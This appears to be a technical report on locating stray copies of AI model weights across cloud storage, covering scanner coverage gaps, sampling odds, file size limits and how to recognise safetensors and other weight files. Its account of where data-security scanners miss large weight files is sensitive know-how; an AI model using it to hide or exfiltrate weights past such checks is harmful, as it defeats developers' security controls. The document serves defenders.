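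Cortex's permissions let its disk scanner copy and share only snapshots that carry its own tag, and Palo Alto Networks states that "customer-owned snapshots are never shared". This rule stops the vendor from copying customers' backups, but it also means that the scanner can't open copy C. Cortex may still list copy C, because its inventory has a page for backups such as those made by AWS's backup service, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Data assets*. That service could well have made the nightly snapshot. Copy C would then appear as one backup among many, with nothing to connect it to a model. Cortex does classify snapshots of Amazon's managed databases, so the gap concerns disk snapshots in particular.

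Netskope's instructions refer to volumes "within EC2 Instances", Amazon's name for its cloud machines. They also require a policy that gives the tool full control over those machines, whereas most of the tools here need little more than read access. A cautious security team might refuse, and would then get no volume scans. According to *Supported Data Stores and File Types*, Zscaler scans AWS and Azure machines and their associated disks. It supports only buckets on Google's cloud, so a developer that trains there would have no disk coverage.

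Wiz and Orca Security both read the disks of working machines and present this as covering the customer's whole environment. Orca Security's *Data Security Posture Management (DSPM)* mentions files in virtual machines, buckets and containers, and includes "shadow data" in its coverage. Orphaned snapshots are a classic example of shadow data, but neither company's description mentions them or unattached disks. *System and method for providing security posture management for ai applications* (Luttwak, Schindel and colleagues, 2026), a patent assigned to Wiz, claims a method that can inspect a cloned disk and detect an AI model stored on part of an AI pipeline. The patent doesn't show that Wiz's product does this, and a forgotten snapshot may no longer belong to any pipeline. Rubrik's announcement of the Laminar purchase leaves it unclear whether Rubrik's own product scans orphaned snapshots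 or unattached disks.

Varonis (2026) announced that its software can discover every orphaned snapshot in a customer's AWS environment and identify whether it contains sensitive data. In an older white paper, Cyera calls unattached volumes and orphaned snapshots "ghost" data stores and describes analysing existing snapshots. If both claims are accurate, these tools would at least alert somebody to copy C, which most of the other vendors don't promise.

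They are less certain to open the shards. The Varonis announcement is about "shadow databases" and describes classification "down to individual columns", which safetensors files don't have. Cyera's method for disks also looks for database files. A snapshot with no database on it might therefore appear as orphaned but free of sensitive data, and an administrator could reasonably treat it as low priority and still miss Copy C.

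Tools that check settings can catch an unattached disk before it becomes an orphaned snapshot. Trend Micro's *Unused EBS Volumes* describes a rule that flags volumes not attached to a machine, mainly to save money but also to cut off access to any sensitive data on them. It recommends backing up the data before deleting the volume and notes that snapshots cost less. An administrator who follows this advice closes the alert but creates another copy of the data.

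A developer can get a DSPM tool to scan orphaned snapshots by restoring each one as a volume and attaching it to a running machine that the tool covers. The provider's interface lists snapshots and the volumes they came from, so a script can find those whose volume no longer exists. The restored volumes must still meet the tool's limits on size and file system. This is reasonable to do once, but it would be slow with thousands of nightly backups, and the developer might do better to delete old snapshots on a schedule.

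### Stores that AI developers use and scanners rarely list

The vendors built their lists around the storage that ordinary businesses use. Training a large model also uses kinds of storage that few other companies have, and a checkpoint often passes through them before reaching a bucket.

Parallel file systems, such as Lustre, are the most important storage missing from the supported lists for Cortex, Defender for Cloud and Zscaler. They spread files over many servers so that hundreds of GPU machines can read and write at once, which makes them a natural place for a training run to save checkpoints. Cortex does classify on-premises file shares that use NFS or SMB, the standard protocols for office and server file sharing. A developer might be able to offer its parallel file system to Cortex as an NFS share, but it would have to set this up itself, and reading petabytes that way could be slow.

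Many GPU machines have fast drives inside the server, which engineers use as scratch space for weights. On a rented cloud machine, the provider can't take a snapshot of these drives, so the agentless procedure fails at its first step. AWS's malware scanner, for example, rejects machine images that have only this temporary storage. The data disappears when the customer gives up the machine, which limits the risk. On GPU servers that the developer owns, the drives keep their contents until somebody wipes them, and a tool that works through a cloud provider's interface can't reach them.

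Weights can also be inside a container image, which packages a program with the files it needs. Engineers sometimes put a model in the image so that a serving machine can start without a separate download, and the image then stays in a registry after newer ones replace it. Wiz scans containers and registries, and Orca Security scans files in containers. Cortex also scans registries, but customers turn that scan on separately, and it is meant to find software vulnerabilities. Trend Micro's agentless scanner skips images above 1 GB, so it would skip any image that contained even one 4.7 GB shard of the example model.

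A model registry is a catalogue in which teams record numbered versions of their models. The lists for Cortex, Defender for Cloud and Zscaler include no model registries, although Cortex covers Databricks catalogues, which it labels as databases. This omission matters less than the omission of parallel file systems, because many registries store the weight files in an ordinary bucket, and a tool connected to that bucket's account can list them without supporting the registry. If someone removes a model's registry entry but leaves the files behind, a scan could find them only in the bucket.

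## Which files a scan lists, samples and opens

A DSPM tool that can read a bucket can list every file in it, but most tools open only a sample, and some skip files above a certain size. A checkpoint usually consists of a few very large files, so a sample can easily miss them even though they are easy to spot in a list.

### What a listing shows

An Amazon S3 listing can give each object's name, size in bytes, storage class and last-modified date. For copy A, the checkpoint that an engineer copied to resume a run, the listing would show 30 objects of about 4.7 GB each, with numbered .safetensors names. Anyone familiar with checkpoints would recognise it without opening a file.

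Cloud providers offer scheduled listings of stored files, so a developer can get one without a DSPM tool. AWS's *Cataloging and analyzing your data with S3 Inventory* describes a service that lists a bucket's objects daily or weekly, in files that people can search with SQL. A list may leave out recently added objects, but this hardly matters for a weight file that has been in the bucket for months. Azure and Google Cloud have similar reports.

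S3 Inventory also covers storage that Macie, AWS's sensitive-data scanner, doesn't open. It can list every version of an object and record the storage class, so it would show both forms of copy B, with the deleted shards as old versions and the archived shards under Deep Archive. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports S3 Inventory* (2026), inventory reports now cover the high-speed storage that Macie skips, too.

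The main weakness is that somebody has to configure the report on each bucket, and an engineer who makes a temporary bucket is unlikely to do so. A security team can write a script that turns the report on for every bucket in the accounts it manages. The team should also restrict access to the reports, because anyone who can read them learns the names and sizes of all the objects, including the official copy of the weights. AWS's *S3 Metadata live inventory tables schema* describes an alternative, a searchable table with one row for the current state of each object. AWS charges for adding objects that are already in the bucket to the table.

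CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, offers a daily or weekly report for its object storage. A developer whose DSPM tool doesn't support CoreWeave might depend on this report to see what it has left there. The report can include the date each object was last read, and CoreWeave describes using that date to find "cold" objects to delete. A large checkpoint that nobody has read for a year may well have been forgotten. S3 Inventory has a comparable date only for objects in Intelligent-Tiering, a storage class that moves unused data to cheaper tiers, and AWS warns that the date may not reflect every access.

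Microsoft Purview, a data catalogue whose classification engine Defender for Cloud also uses, can list files without sampling their contents. Purview has three scan levels. Level 1 records basic details such as a file's name, size and full path. Level 2 adds the column structure of tables, and level 3 reads a sample of the contents and applies classification rules to it. By default, Purview uses the highest level available for a data source, but customers can choose a lower one for some sources. A level 1 scan would collect enough to search for weights if Purview records the shards at all. The .safetensors extension isn't on its list of supported file types, although customers can add extensions.

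### Searching a listing for weights

A search of a bucket listing can run in four steps.

1. Keep the objects larger than 1 GB.
2. Group them by bucket and by prefix, here the part of the name before the last slash, which works like a folder.
3. Look for groups in which most objects are nearly the same size. The last shard of a checkpoint is often smaller than the rest.
4. Check the names for numbering such as "00001-of-00030" and for extensions such as .safetensors.

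Suppose a developer has a million objects, and the 20,000 larger than 1 GB are in 600 folders. One person could look through those folders in a day or two. Copy A would stand out early because its files have both equal sizes and numbered names.

A developer that still has the official copy can also search for its exact file sizes. A shard's size depends mainly on how many parameters it holds and how many bytes each takes, not on the parameters' values. An ordinary copy therefore has the same 30 file sizes as the original, even if someone has renamed the files. Another checkpoint from the same run would match too, or very nearly, if the same software saved it with the same settings. S3 Inventory can also include each object's ETag, a hash (a short string computed from the object's contents). A matching ETag is strong evidence of a duplicate, but a different one proves little because the value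 can depend on how somebody uploaded and encrypted the object.

The search works less well when the weights aren't in large files. Some training software saves a checkpoint as thousands of small chunks with uninformative names. If it splits a 140 GB checkpoint into 3,000 chunks, each is about 47 MB, far below the 1 GB threshold. Adding up the sizes in each folder before applying the threshold would catch this checkpoint, but it would leave more folders to check.

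Disk images are harder to search because a virtual machine's disk exported to a bucket is listed as one large file, whatever is on it. Snapshots and volumes have no object listing, so the search can't find copy C at all. Interrupted uploads are a smaller gap. S3 keeps the parts it has received until somebody removes them, but S3 Inventory doesn't count them in its sizes.

The search also flags many files that aren't weights. Videos, database dumps and backups are often larger than 1 GB. An AI developer's training data is harder to rule out, because engineers split large datasets into numbered pieces of similar size and often name them with the same "-of-" pattern as weights. The file extension usually distinguishes them. Downloaded public models are more difficult to exclude because they are weights, and they may have the same format and naming as the developer's own. Comparing exact file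 sizes with the official copies would remove most of them.

### Why tools open only a sample

A tool usually can't tell from a file's name and size whether it holds the data that DSPM vendors mainly look for. It has to read a spreadsheet called notes.xlsx, for example, to find out whether it contains health records. Reading everything is expensive. At a dollar per gigabyte, one pass over a petabyte would cost $1 million. AWS gives cost as a reason for sampling, and says Macie can find unknown sensitive data for a fraction of the cost of targeted scans of whole buckets. *AWS Amazon Macie Service Limits*, a third-party list from AWS Fundamentals, also gives a default limit of 5 TB of inspected data per account each month, which customers can ask AWS to raise.

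Sampling works well for ordinary sensitive data but can miss model weights. If a bucket contains 100,000 customer files, a sample of a few is enough to show the bucket is sensitive. But a checkpoint may be only 30 objects in a bucket full of logs and test results, so a sample that small could easily miss it.

Macie uses the listing to decide what to sample. According to AWS's *How automated sensitive data discovery works*, it groups objects that are likely to have similar contents, using details such as bucket, prefix, storage class, extension and date. It then analyses a few from each group. Each day it spreads the work over as many buckets as possible and gives priority to new or recently changed objects. It doesn't analyse an unchanged object twice.

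Defender for Cloud reads up to 20 MB per file, but only in the containers it selects. Microsoft doesn't explain how the selection works, so a developer can't tell whether a container full of weight shards would be selected.

Netskope lets customers choose what percentage of files to sample on an Amazon disk volume, but its scanner samples at most 1,000 files per scan, even when set to 100 percent. Later scans cover the rest. A disk with 200,000 files would need 200 scans, which would take more than six months if run daily or almost four years if run weekly.

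Cyera's *Advancing Sensitive Data Classification in the Age of AI* describes using machine learning to cluster similar files and reading small samples from each cluster. Any sample from a cluster containing only the 30 shards of copy A would include part of the checkpoint, but if the software clustered the shards with thousands of videos, the sample might contain only videos. Cyera doesn't state which features make two files similar.

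### The chance of missing every shard

The chance of a miss is easiest to calculate for a uniform sample, in which every object is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose the developer has N objects, K of them are shards of a forgotten checkpoint, and the tool opens n objects. Write C(N, n) for the number of different ways to pick n objects from N. Of these possible samples, C(N − K, n) contain no shards, so the chance of missing the whole checkpoint is:

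P(miss) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^K

The sample leaves out any particular shard with probability 1 − n/N. When K is small compared with N, leaving out one shard barely changes the chance of leaving out the next, so multiplying the K probabilities gives the approximation.

With a million objects, 30 shards and a sample of 1,000, the result is 0.999^30, or about 0.97. The scan misses every shard about 97% of the time. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, (1 − n/N)^30 has to equal 0.05. Solving for n gives:

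n = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/30)) ≈ 95,000

The tool would have to open almost a tenth of everything the developer stores. Copy D, the compressed archive, is a single object, so K is 1 and the chance of drawing it equals the share of objects the tool opens.

| Objects opened, out of a million | Chance of missing all 30 shards of copy A | Chance of missing copy D |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 99.9% |
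| 10,000 | 74% | 99% |
| 50,000 | 21% | 95% |
| 95,000 | 5% | 90.5% |
| 500,000 | Less than one in a billion | 50% |

Sampling would be more likely to find the same 140 GB if it were stored in small pieces. If the training software had saved it as 3,000 chunks, a sample of 1,000 objects would miss them all only about 5% of the time. A search for files over 1 GB would miss these small chunks, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

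Repeated scans help, but slowly. A tool that opens 1,000 objects per scan and never opens the same one twice needs 95 scans to have a 95% chance of opening part of copy A. That takes about three months of daily scans or nearly two years of weekly ones. Avoiding repeats makes little difference for copy A, since a tool that drew a fresh random sample each time would need about 100 scans. It matters more for copy D, because after 1,000 scans a tool that avoids repeats has certainly opened the archive, while one that draws fresh samples still has about a 37% chance of having missed it.

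These calculations assume that the collection of files stays the same. If engineers add 10,000 objects a day and a tool that opens 1,000 a day always takes the newest, it never gets to the older files. Macie prefers new objects, but it also favours buckets that it hasn't analysed yet. A preference for new files makes a checkpoint most likely to be selected just after someone creates it, when the engineer probably still remembers it. If a developer turns on the tool a year later, the checkpoint is no longer new and is less likely to be selected.

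Sampling by group can improve the odds much more than extra scans. Suppose copy A is in a folder with ten small files, making 40 objects, and the tool opens three objects from every folder. The chance that all three are small files is:

(10 × 9 × 8) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 1.2%

If the million objects are in 5,000 folders, the tool opens at most 15,000 objects in total. A uniform sample of 15,000 would miss copy A about 64% of the time. Grouping works here because the shards are together in one folder and make up most of its files. It would help little in finding copy D in a folder with 10,000 other files, unless the tool also grouped by extension and .dat files were rare there.

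### Limits on file size

A size limit is worse than a small sample because repeated scans don't overcome it. If copy A's shards were on a disk volume, Netskope's 1 GB limit would make every scan miss them, whatever the sampling rate. That limit comes from Netskope's older instructions. Its newer documentation still describes a sampling percentage but doesn't mention the 1 GB limit or the 1,000-file limit, so it is unclear whether they still apply. A customer could test the 1 GB limit by scanning a test volume that holds a larger text file with made-up personal data near the start.

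Customers set some size limits themselves. Netwrix's *AWS*, a scanner settings guide, describes a field for the largest file to process, in megabytes. An administrator might set a low limit to speed up scans of office documents, without considering that it also excludes every checkpoint.

Macie's file size limits depend on the file type. AWS Fundamentals lists 8 GB for gzip archives, ZIP archives and Parquet files (a format for large tables), and 20 GB for TAR archives and plain text. Macie extracts at most 10 GB from an archive. AWS can change these limits, so a developer should check them in its account's Service Quotas console.

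Copy D is far above all of these limits. Trained weights contain few patterns that a compression program can use, so a compressed archive of the 140 GB would probably still be larger than 100 GB. The table compares the limits by size alone.

| Scanner | Size limit | A 4.7 GB shard | An archive over 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope, disk volumes | 1 GB, or 10 MB for images | Too large | Too large |
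| AWS Macie, gzip and ZIP | 8 GB | – | Too large |
| AWS Macie, TAR | 20 GB | – | Too large |
| AWS malware scanner for S3 | 100 GB | Within the limit | Too large |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | None stated; reads up to 20 MB per file | Could read part of it | Could read part of it |

The malware scanner looks for viruses rather than sensitive data, but its history shows that vendors can raise these limits. AWS's *Malware Protection for S3 Expands File Size and Archive Scanning Limits* (2025) announced that the maximum file size had risen from 5 GB to 100 GB, and the maximum number of files per archive from 1,000 to 10,000. AWS's *Quotas in Malware Protection for S3* now lists an archive limit of 100,000 files. AWS invites customers with objects over 100 GB to ask about a higher size limit. The old limit would barely have covered the example's 4.7 GB shards, and would have excluded 10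 GB shards. Microsoft's separate scanner for AI models has a limit of 10 GB.

A virus scanner has reason to read a whole file because malicious code could be anywhere in it. A tool that only needs to identify a file can read a small part, and S3 lets programs fetch part of an object. Reading 20 MB from each of copy A's shards would total 600 MB, about 0.4% of the checkpoint. The start of a safetensors file describes its contents, so even the first few kilobytes could be enough to identify it. Reading part of a large file therefore saves almost as much as skipping it.

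A tool that can read part of a file may still fail to classify large files. Purview reads the first 20 MB of office documents, but it doesn't classify those larger than 20 MB and records only basic details such as the name. Microsoft doesn't state whether Defender for Cloud, which uses Purview's engine, applies the same rule.

Customers can sometimes see that a limit has stopped a scan. AWS's *Assessing automated sensitive data discovery coverage* explains that Macie reports the problems that kept it from analysing objects in particular buckets. A developer could use these reports to find buckets to check by hand, though they wouldn't identify a model.

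### Copies A and D in practice

Macie counts the 30 shards in copy A but doesn't open any, because it samples only files with supported extensions, and .safetensors isn't one of them. Its sampling method ought to suit copy A otherwise. The shards share a bucket, prefix, storage class and extension, and an engineer copied them at about the same time, so they would probably form a group of their own.

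Macie may open the files stored beside the weights. A checkpoint usually comes with small JSON files that contain settings and vocabulary, and Macie supports JSON. Each time it finds nothing sensitive in an object, it lowers the bucket's sensitivity score. A bucket with an unreleased model could therefore end up labeled "Not sensitive" because of a few settings files. AWS warns that the score doesn't indicate how important a bucket is to its owner, but an administrator with thousands of buckets may well check those with that label last. In that case, the administrator is less likely to find copy A than if the scan had never run and the bucket were still labeled "Not yet analyzed".

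Copy D's .dat extension isn't among those that AWS names for Macie. Netskope's newer list of supported types includes .dat, but as the format of Yahoo Instant Messenger's chat history. Renaming the file to .gz wouldn't be enough to make Purview open it, because Purview opens a gzip file only if it contains a single CSV table.

A search of the listing does find copy D, as one very large file with an uninformative name. It has no numbered shards and no exact size to match, so a person has to decide whether to investigate it. A typical bucket has few files over 100 GB, so a developer could reasonably check them all. S3 Inventory can show which AWS account owns the object, but not which engineer uploaded it. If nobody remembers the file, someone will have to unpack at least the beginning of the archive to learn what it contains.

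## How a weight file can be recognised

Software can recognise an ordinary weight file from its first few kilobytes, even if the file has a misleading name. Working out whose model it is takes more effort. A developer needs to do both, because many of the weight files on its systems may be public models that engineers have downloaded. If a search reported all of them, the few that hold the developer's own unreleased weights would be hard to find.

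### The safetensors layout

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies the format used for the shards in the running example. Hugging Face is an AI company that hosts public models. A safetensors file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header, N. The number is little-endian, which means that its least significant byte comes first.
2. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a text format for structured data. It must begin with an opening brace and may end with spaces as padding.
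3. The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

The numbers are grouped into blocks called tensors, such as one layer's table of weights. The header lists each tensor by name, with three fields. The "dtype" field gives the number format, "shape" gives the dimensions, and "data_offsets" gives where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counting from the end of the header. An optional "__metadata__" entry can hold text notes.

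A very small file might hold a single 2 × 2 tensor called "w" in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common in AI training. Its header would be:

`{"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}`

This header is 57 bytes long. The four numbers take 2 bytes each, so without padding the file is 8 + 57 + 8 = 73 bytes long.

The reference library writes 80 bytes instead because, according to its source code (safetensors' *tensor.rs*), it pads the header with spaces to a multiple of 8 bytes, here 64. The library can read files with or without this padding.

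| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 in hexadecimal, which is the number 64 |
| 8–64 | The 57 characters of JSON |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces |
| 72–79 | The four weights |

Many file formats begin with a signature, a fixed series of bytes that identifies them. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, which varies, so it has no signature at byte 0, but some of its opening bytes are predictable. The reference library rejects any header longer than 100,000,000 bytes, and that number fits in four bytes, so bytes 4 to 7 are always zero. Byte 8 is the opening brace of the JSON header. Random data would match those five bytes about once in a trillion files, but other formats could also put a length before JSON, so a recogniser should check more than these bytes.

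### A recogniser for safetensors

A program can test a file in six steps.

1. Read the first 8 bytes as a little-endian number, N. Reject the file if N is zero, above 100,000,000, or larger than the file size minus 8.
2. Check that byte 8 is an opening brace.
3. Read the N bytes of the header and parse them as JSON, ignoring any spaces at the end.
4. Check that every entry except "__metadata__" has a dtype, a shape and a pair of data_offsets.
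5. Sort the tensors by offset. The first must begin at 0, and each later one must begin where the previous one ended. Each tensor's length in bytes must equal its number of elements, times the bits per element, divided by 8.
6. Check that the last tensor ends where the file does:

8 + N + end of last tensor = file size

In the small example, the tensor has 2 × 2 elements of 16 bits each, or 8 bytes in total, which matches its offsets. The sum in the last step is 8 + 64 + 8 = 80 bytes, which is the file size.

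The offsets make a strong test because the specification doesn't allow gaps in the data. Hugging Face forbids gaps to prevent polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the library didn't check the offsets against the total size of the data. The library now does, so a recogniser can apply the same test without rejecting files that the library would load.

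Testing a large checkpoint this way requires reading very little data. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example has 720 tensors, or 24 in each shard, then each header is roughly 3 KB at about 120 bytes per entry. The bucket's listing already gives the file sizes, so a tool could confirm all 30 shards of copy A by reading less than 100 KB of its 140 GB.

A small mistake in a recogniser can make it miss most real files. Grüning's *Add safetensors datatype* added a recogniser to Galaxy, an open platform for analysing scientific data. It performs most of the checks above, but it also requires the last byte of the header to be a closing brace. The reference library's padding puts a space there unless the JSON's length is a multiple of 8, which should be true of about one file in eight. That version would accept the unpadded 73-byte file and reject the 80-byte one. A later change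 may have fixed this, but developers should still test any recogniser on files from their own training software.

The tool should still report a file that fails the last step. If a transfer stopped after 4 GB of a 4.7 GB shard, the reference library would not load the result, but most of the shard's weights would still be there, and a short program could read them. The tool should label such a file as a damaged weight file.

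A file that passes every check holds tensors, but they aren't always weights. Engineers also use the format for optimiser states and for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text or images. The tensor names and shapes usually show whether a file contains weights. For example, one of the library's tests builds a stand-in for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a 50,257 × 768 tensor called "wte" and numbered layers with names such as "h.0.attn.c_attn.weight". Numbered layers like these are typical of a neural network. Multiplying each tensor's dimensions and adding the results gives the network's number of parameters.

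### Other weight formats

Most other formats have a clearer signature than safetensors, but several share it with files that have nothing to do with AI.

| Format | How the file begins | What makes it ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, for running language models on ordinary computers | The letters GGUF, then a version number | Very little |
| HDF5, which older Keras models use | Byte 89 (hexadecimal), then HDF | Scientists use it for many kinds of data |
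| PyTorch, current format | PK, the signature of a ZIP file | Word documents and Java programs begin the same way |
| PyTorch, older format | Usually byte 80 (hexadecimal), then a version number | Any Python object in the "pickle" format can begin this way |
| ONNX, for moving models between programs | No fixed signature | Large models keep their weights in a second file of raw numbers |
| NumPy array (.npy) | Byte 93 (hexadecimal), then NUMPY | It can hold any array of numbers |
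| NumPy archive (.npz) | PK | Same as for any ZIP file |
| PyTorch distributed checkpoint | Varies | Names such as \_\_0_0.distcp; a separate file holds the index |
| JAX distributed checkpoint | Varies | Often compressed pieces with meaningless names; separate files hold the index |

Palo Alto Networks' *supported model formats* adds less common ones, such as MXNet and Huawei's OM.

For ZIP-based formats, a tool can read the archive's directory and look for the file names that PyTorch uses, such as data.pkl. It shouldn't load the model to identify it. Hugging Face classes pickle files as unsafe because loading one can run any code its author put inside.

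ONNX uses a general data format called protobuf, which Hugging Face describes as having a hard limit of 2 GB per file. A 140 GB model therefore has to keep almost all its weights outside the main ONNX file. A recogniser needs both parts to identify the weights, because the main file mostly describes the model and the external data is only raw numbers.

Distributed checkpoints are probably the hardest weight files for a large developer to recognise. During training, many machines write their own pieces of the model at once, and a small index file records which piece holds which tensor. A tool that samples only the pieces may find nothing that identifies a model, so it should also look for the index in the same folder. PyTorch usually calls this file ".metadata", and recent JAX software often uses one called "manifest.ocdbt". If an engineer copied the pieces without the index, the tool has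 to rely on the numbers stored in the pieces.

### What general file identifiers recognise

Several free programs identify files by their contents, but their support for weight formats is recent and incomplete, so a developer may still need to write its own recogniser.

The Unix command "file" uses libmagic, a library with a database of rules. Each rule compares the data at a given position in the file with an expected value, according to an Arch Linux manual page. This works well for GGUF, but libmagic had no rule for it until 2025. Peterson (2025), in *Add support for gguf files*, reported that the command identified a GGUF model only as "data". His proposed rule also reads details from the header, so the command identified the same model as a version 3 GGUF file with 389 tensors and the architecture "bert". The maintainer accepted the rule that March. Another user welcomed it because Ollama,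 a program for running models locally, names each stored model with only a string of letters and digits.

Version 5.47 of the software includes the GGUF rule, and *MFV* (Li, 2026) added that version to the FreeBSD operating system in June 2026. The update changed dozens of rule files, but none has a name that refers to safetensors. A safetensors rule could still be in a file with another name, so a developer should test the command on one of its own shards. The developer could also write a rule that looks for four zero bytes at position 4 and an opening brace at position 8, to pick out candidates for the full six-step check.

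Format registries have also been slow. PRONOM, the registry of the UK's National Archives, added version 2 of GGUF on 9 June 2026, almost three years after the format appeared. The signature in PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* (2026) includes the version number, so it wouldn't match Peterson's version 3 file.

Google's Magika identifies file types with a small neural network trained on examples of each type. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) lists PyTorch, ONNX, NumPy and HDF5 among the newly supported types. In November 2025, the developer documentation, docs.rs' *Enum ContentType*, listed 217 types, including generic ones such as "Unknown binary data", but not safetensors or GGUF. Magika would therefore have to give a shard of copy A a generic or wrong label, although a later version may have added the formats.

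The home page for Google's *Magika* reports about 99% average precision and recall on the company's own test set. Precision is the share of files with a given label that really are of that type, and recall is the share of files of a type that get the right label. The page gives no separate figure for PyTorch or any other weight format, and because the average covers 200 types, Magika could do poorly on a few of them without lowering it much.

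The paper *Magika* (2024) reports that an earlier version of the tool had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99% on 1.2 million files of 113 types. On binary files, it did 4% better than the best existing tool, counting only the types that existing tools supported. These results don't cover the machine-learning formats, which Google added later. The training files came from GitHub and VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, and neither is a typical place to keep multi-gigabyte checkpoints.

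Magika's speed helps when searching a large cloud estate. It takes about 5 milliseconds per file, whatever the size, because it reads only a small part of each. At that rate, one processor could label a million files in under an hour and a half, not counting the time to fetch the data.

| Identifier | Weight formats it lists | Weight formats it doesn't list |
|---|---|---|
| libmagic 5.47 | GGUF | No rule file named for safetensors among the release's changes |
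| Magika, November 2025 | PyTorch, pickle, ONNX, HDF5, NumPy | safetensors, GGUF |
| ClamAV, preliminary support | GGUF, ONNX, TensorFlow Lite | safetensors, PyTorch, pickle, NumPy |

ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, recognises some model file formats but handles those files like any other binary data. Snyder's *Add CL_TYPE_AI_MODEL and associated file type magic signatures* lists the missing formats as ones to consider later.

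Search and document software uses the Apache Tika library to identify files. Tika has a component for Magika, as its *Uses of Package org.apache.tika.mime* shows. A product that identifies files through that component would have the same gaps as the version of Magika it calls. For now, a developer that uses safetensors can't assume that any of these programs will identify its files and should plan to run its own check.

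### Renaming, packing and damage

Content checks ignore the file's name, so renaming doesn't affect them. Other ordinary changes hide the header or remove it.

| What happened to the file | Does the header check work? | Do byte statistics work? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renamed it | Yes | Yes |
| Someone packed it into a TAR archive without compression | Yes, after skipping the archive's own header | Yes |
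| Someone compressed it with gzip | Yes, after decompressing the beginning | Only after decompression |
| Someone encrypted it before uploading it | No | No |
| Its first block is missing | Not for safetensors or GGUF | Yes |

A TAR archive puts a header, usually 512 bytes, before each file. The header gives the file's name and size, so a tool can skip from one header to the next without reading the files' contents. A ZIP archive ends with a directory that lists each file's name, original size and a short checksum. If those checksums match those of the official shards, the tool can identify the model from the directory alone, without decompressing the files.

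A gzip file has no directory listing its contents, so a tool has to decompress it from the beginning. The tool can stop after a few kilobytes, which is enough to see the first safetensors header. Some compressed formats, such as 7z, keep their index at the end, so the tool would also need to read the end of the file.

Encryption defeats these methods only if the engineer encrypted the file before uploading it. The encryption that cloud providers apply to stored data makes no difference to a scanner with the right permissions, because the provider decrypts the data before sending it. If the engineer did encrypt the file, a scanner can normally detect only its size, which grows by a few bytes, and perhaps a marker from the encryption program.

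A file's first block may be missing because the disk belongs to a striped RAID set or because new data has overwritten part of a deleted file. PyTorch's ZIP-based files are easier to recognise without that block than safetensors files are, because the ZIP directory is at the end of the file.

### Recognising weights by their bytes

If a file's header is missing, a tool can still examine the numbers stored in it. Trained weights are mostly close to zero, which leaves a pattern in the bytes that encrypted data doesn't have.

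A BF16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If E is the exponent and F the fraction, its value is:

±2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

The exponent sets the rough size of the number, and the fraction sets its exact value within that range. For example, 0.02 has an exponent of 121 and a fraction of 36, and the file stores it as the bytes A4 3C. The second byte holds the sign and the first seven bits of the exponent, so weights of similar size have the same second byte, apart from the sign bit.

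Suppose a layer's weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, which is a plausible spread for a large language model. The table shows how often each value of the second byte would occur.

| Second byte (hexadecimal) | Size of the weight | Share in the example layer | Share in encrypted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3C or BC | 0.0078 to 0.031 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 3B or BB | 0.0020 to 0.0078 | 23% | 0.8% |
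| 3D or BD | 0.031 to 0.125 | 12% | 0.8% |
| All other values | – | 8% | 98% |

Six of the 256 possible values account for 92% of the weights' second bytes. In encrypted data every value is equally likely, so the same six would account for about 2%. The difference is obvious even in a 4 KB disk block, which holds 2,048 weights. About 1,890 of their second bytes would have one of the six values, compared with about 48 in an encrypted block.

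Lossless compression programs made for model weights use the same pattern by giving short codes to the common exponents. In the example layer, the exponent takes up 8 bits but carries only about 2.5 bits of information. The sign and fraction hardly compress. An ideal program would need about 10.5 bits per weight, reducing the 140 GB to about 92 GB. A general program such as gzip does worse because it isn't designed around the layout of BF16 numbers.

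A practical test should count how often each byte value occurs and check whether a few of them dominate. It shouldn't look for these exact six values, because layers differ in their spread, and a larger spread moves the peak to other byte values. The tool also has to try both odd and even positions, because a fragment may begin in the middle of a number. For 32-bit weights, the pattern is in every fourth byte.

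This test is much better at ruling out encrypted or compressed data than at proving that a fragment holds weights. Embeddings and some scientific measurements are also small numbers in the same formats, so they could look almost the same. Quantised weights, which are rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save space, are harder to recognise because quantisation methods are designed to use all the available values. A positive result is therefore a reason to examine a disk more closely, but another method has to confirm what is there.

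Digital forensics specialists call this kind of problem file-fragment classification. Magika's published accuracy doesn't show how well it classifies fragments, because the tests used whole files rather than pieces from the middle of them.

### Telling one model from another

Once a tool has found weights, the developer needs to separate its own models from public ones. The simplest way is to compare hashes. With a modern method such as SHA-256, two different files will in practice never have the same hash. A developer can collect the hashes of its own models and of popular public ones, then look up each file's hash.

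Hashing a whole file has two drawbacks. The tool must read all of it, unless the storage provider already has a suitable hash, and any change to the file produces a completely different hash. Harmless changes are common. According to comments in the safetensors source code, earlier versions of the library arranged tensors in a different order, so saving the same model again with a newer version could change the file. Splitting the model into 20 shards instead of 30 also changes every shard.

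Hashing each tensor separately avoids both problems. The header shows where each tensor's bytes are, and those bytes stay the same when someone reorders the tensors or moves them between shards. The tool doesn't need to read every tensor. Large language models usually have some small ones, such as lists of scaling factors. A tensor of 8,192 BF16 numbers takes 16 KB, so hashing one from each of 30 shards requires reading about half a megabyte. The developer should choose tensors that training has changed, because an unchanged one may be identical in many models.

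An exact hash stops matching if even one of the numbers it covers changes. Quantisation rounds almost every weight, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, usually alters at least a few numbers in each tensor it touches. However, engineers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on called an adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. The original's hashes then still match, but the adapter is a separate file and needs its own entry in the list.

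### Similarity after quantisation or fine-tuning

A changed tensor still resembles the original, and a tool can measure the resemblance. A common measure is cosine similarity. For the original weights a and the candidate weights b, it is:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

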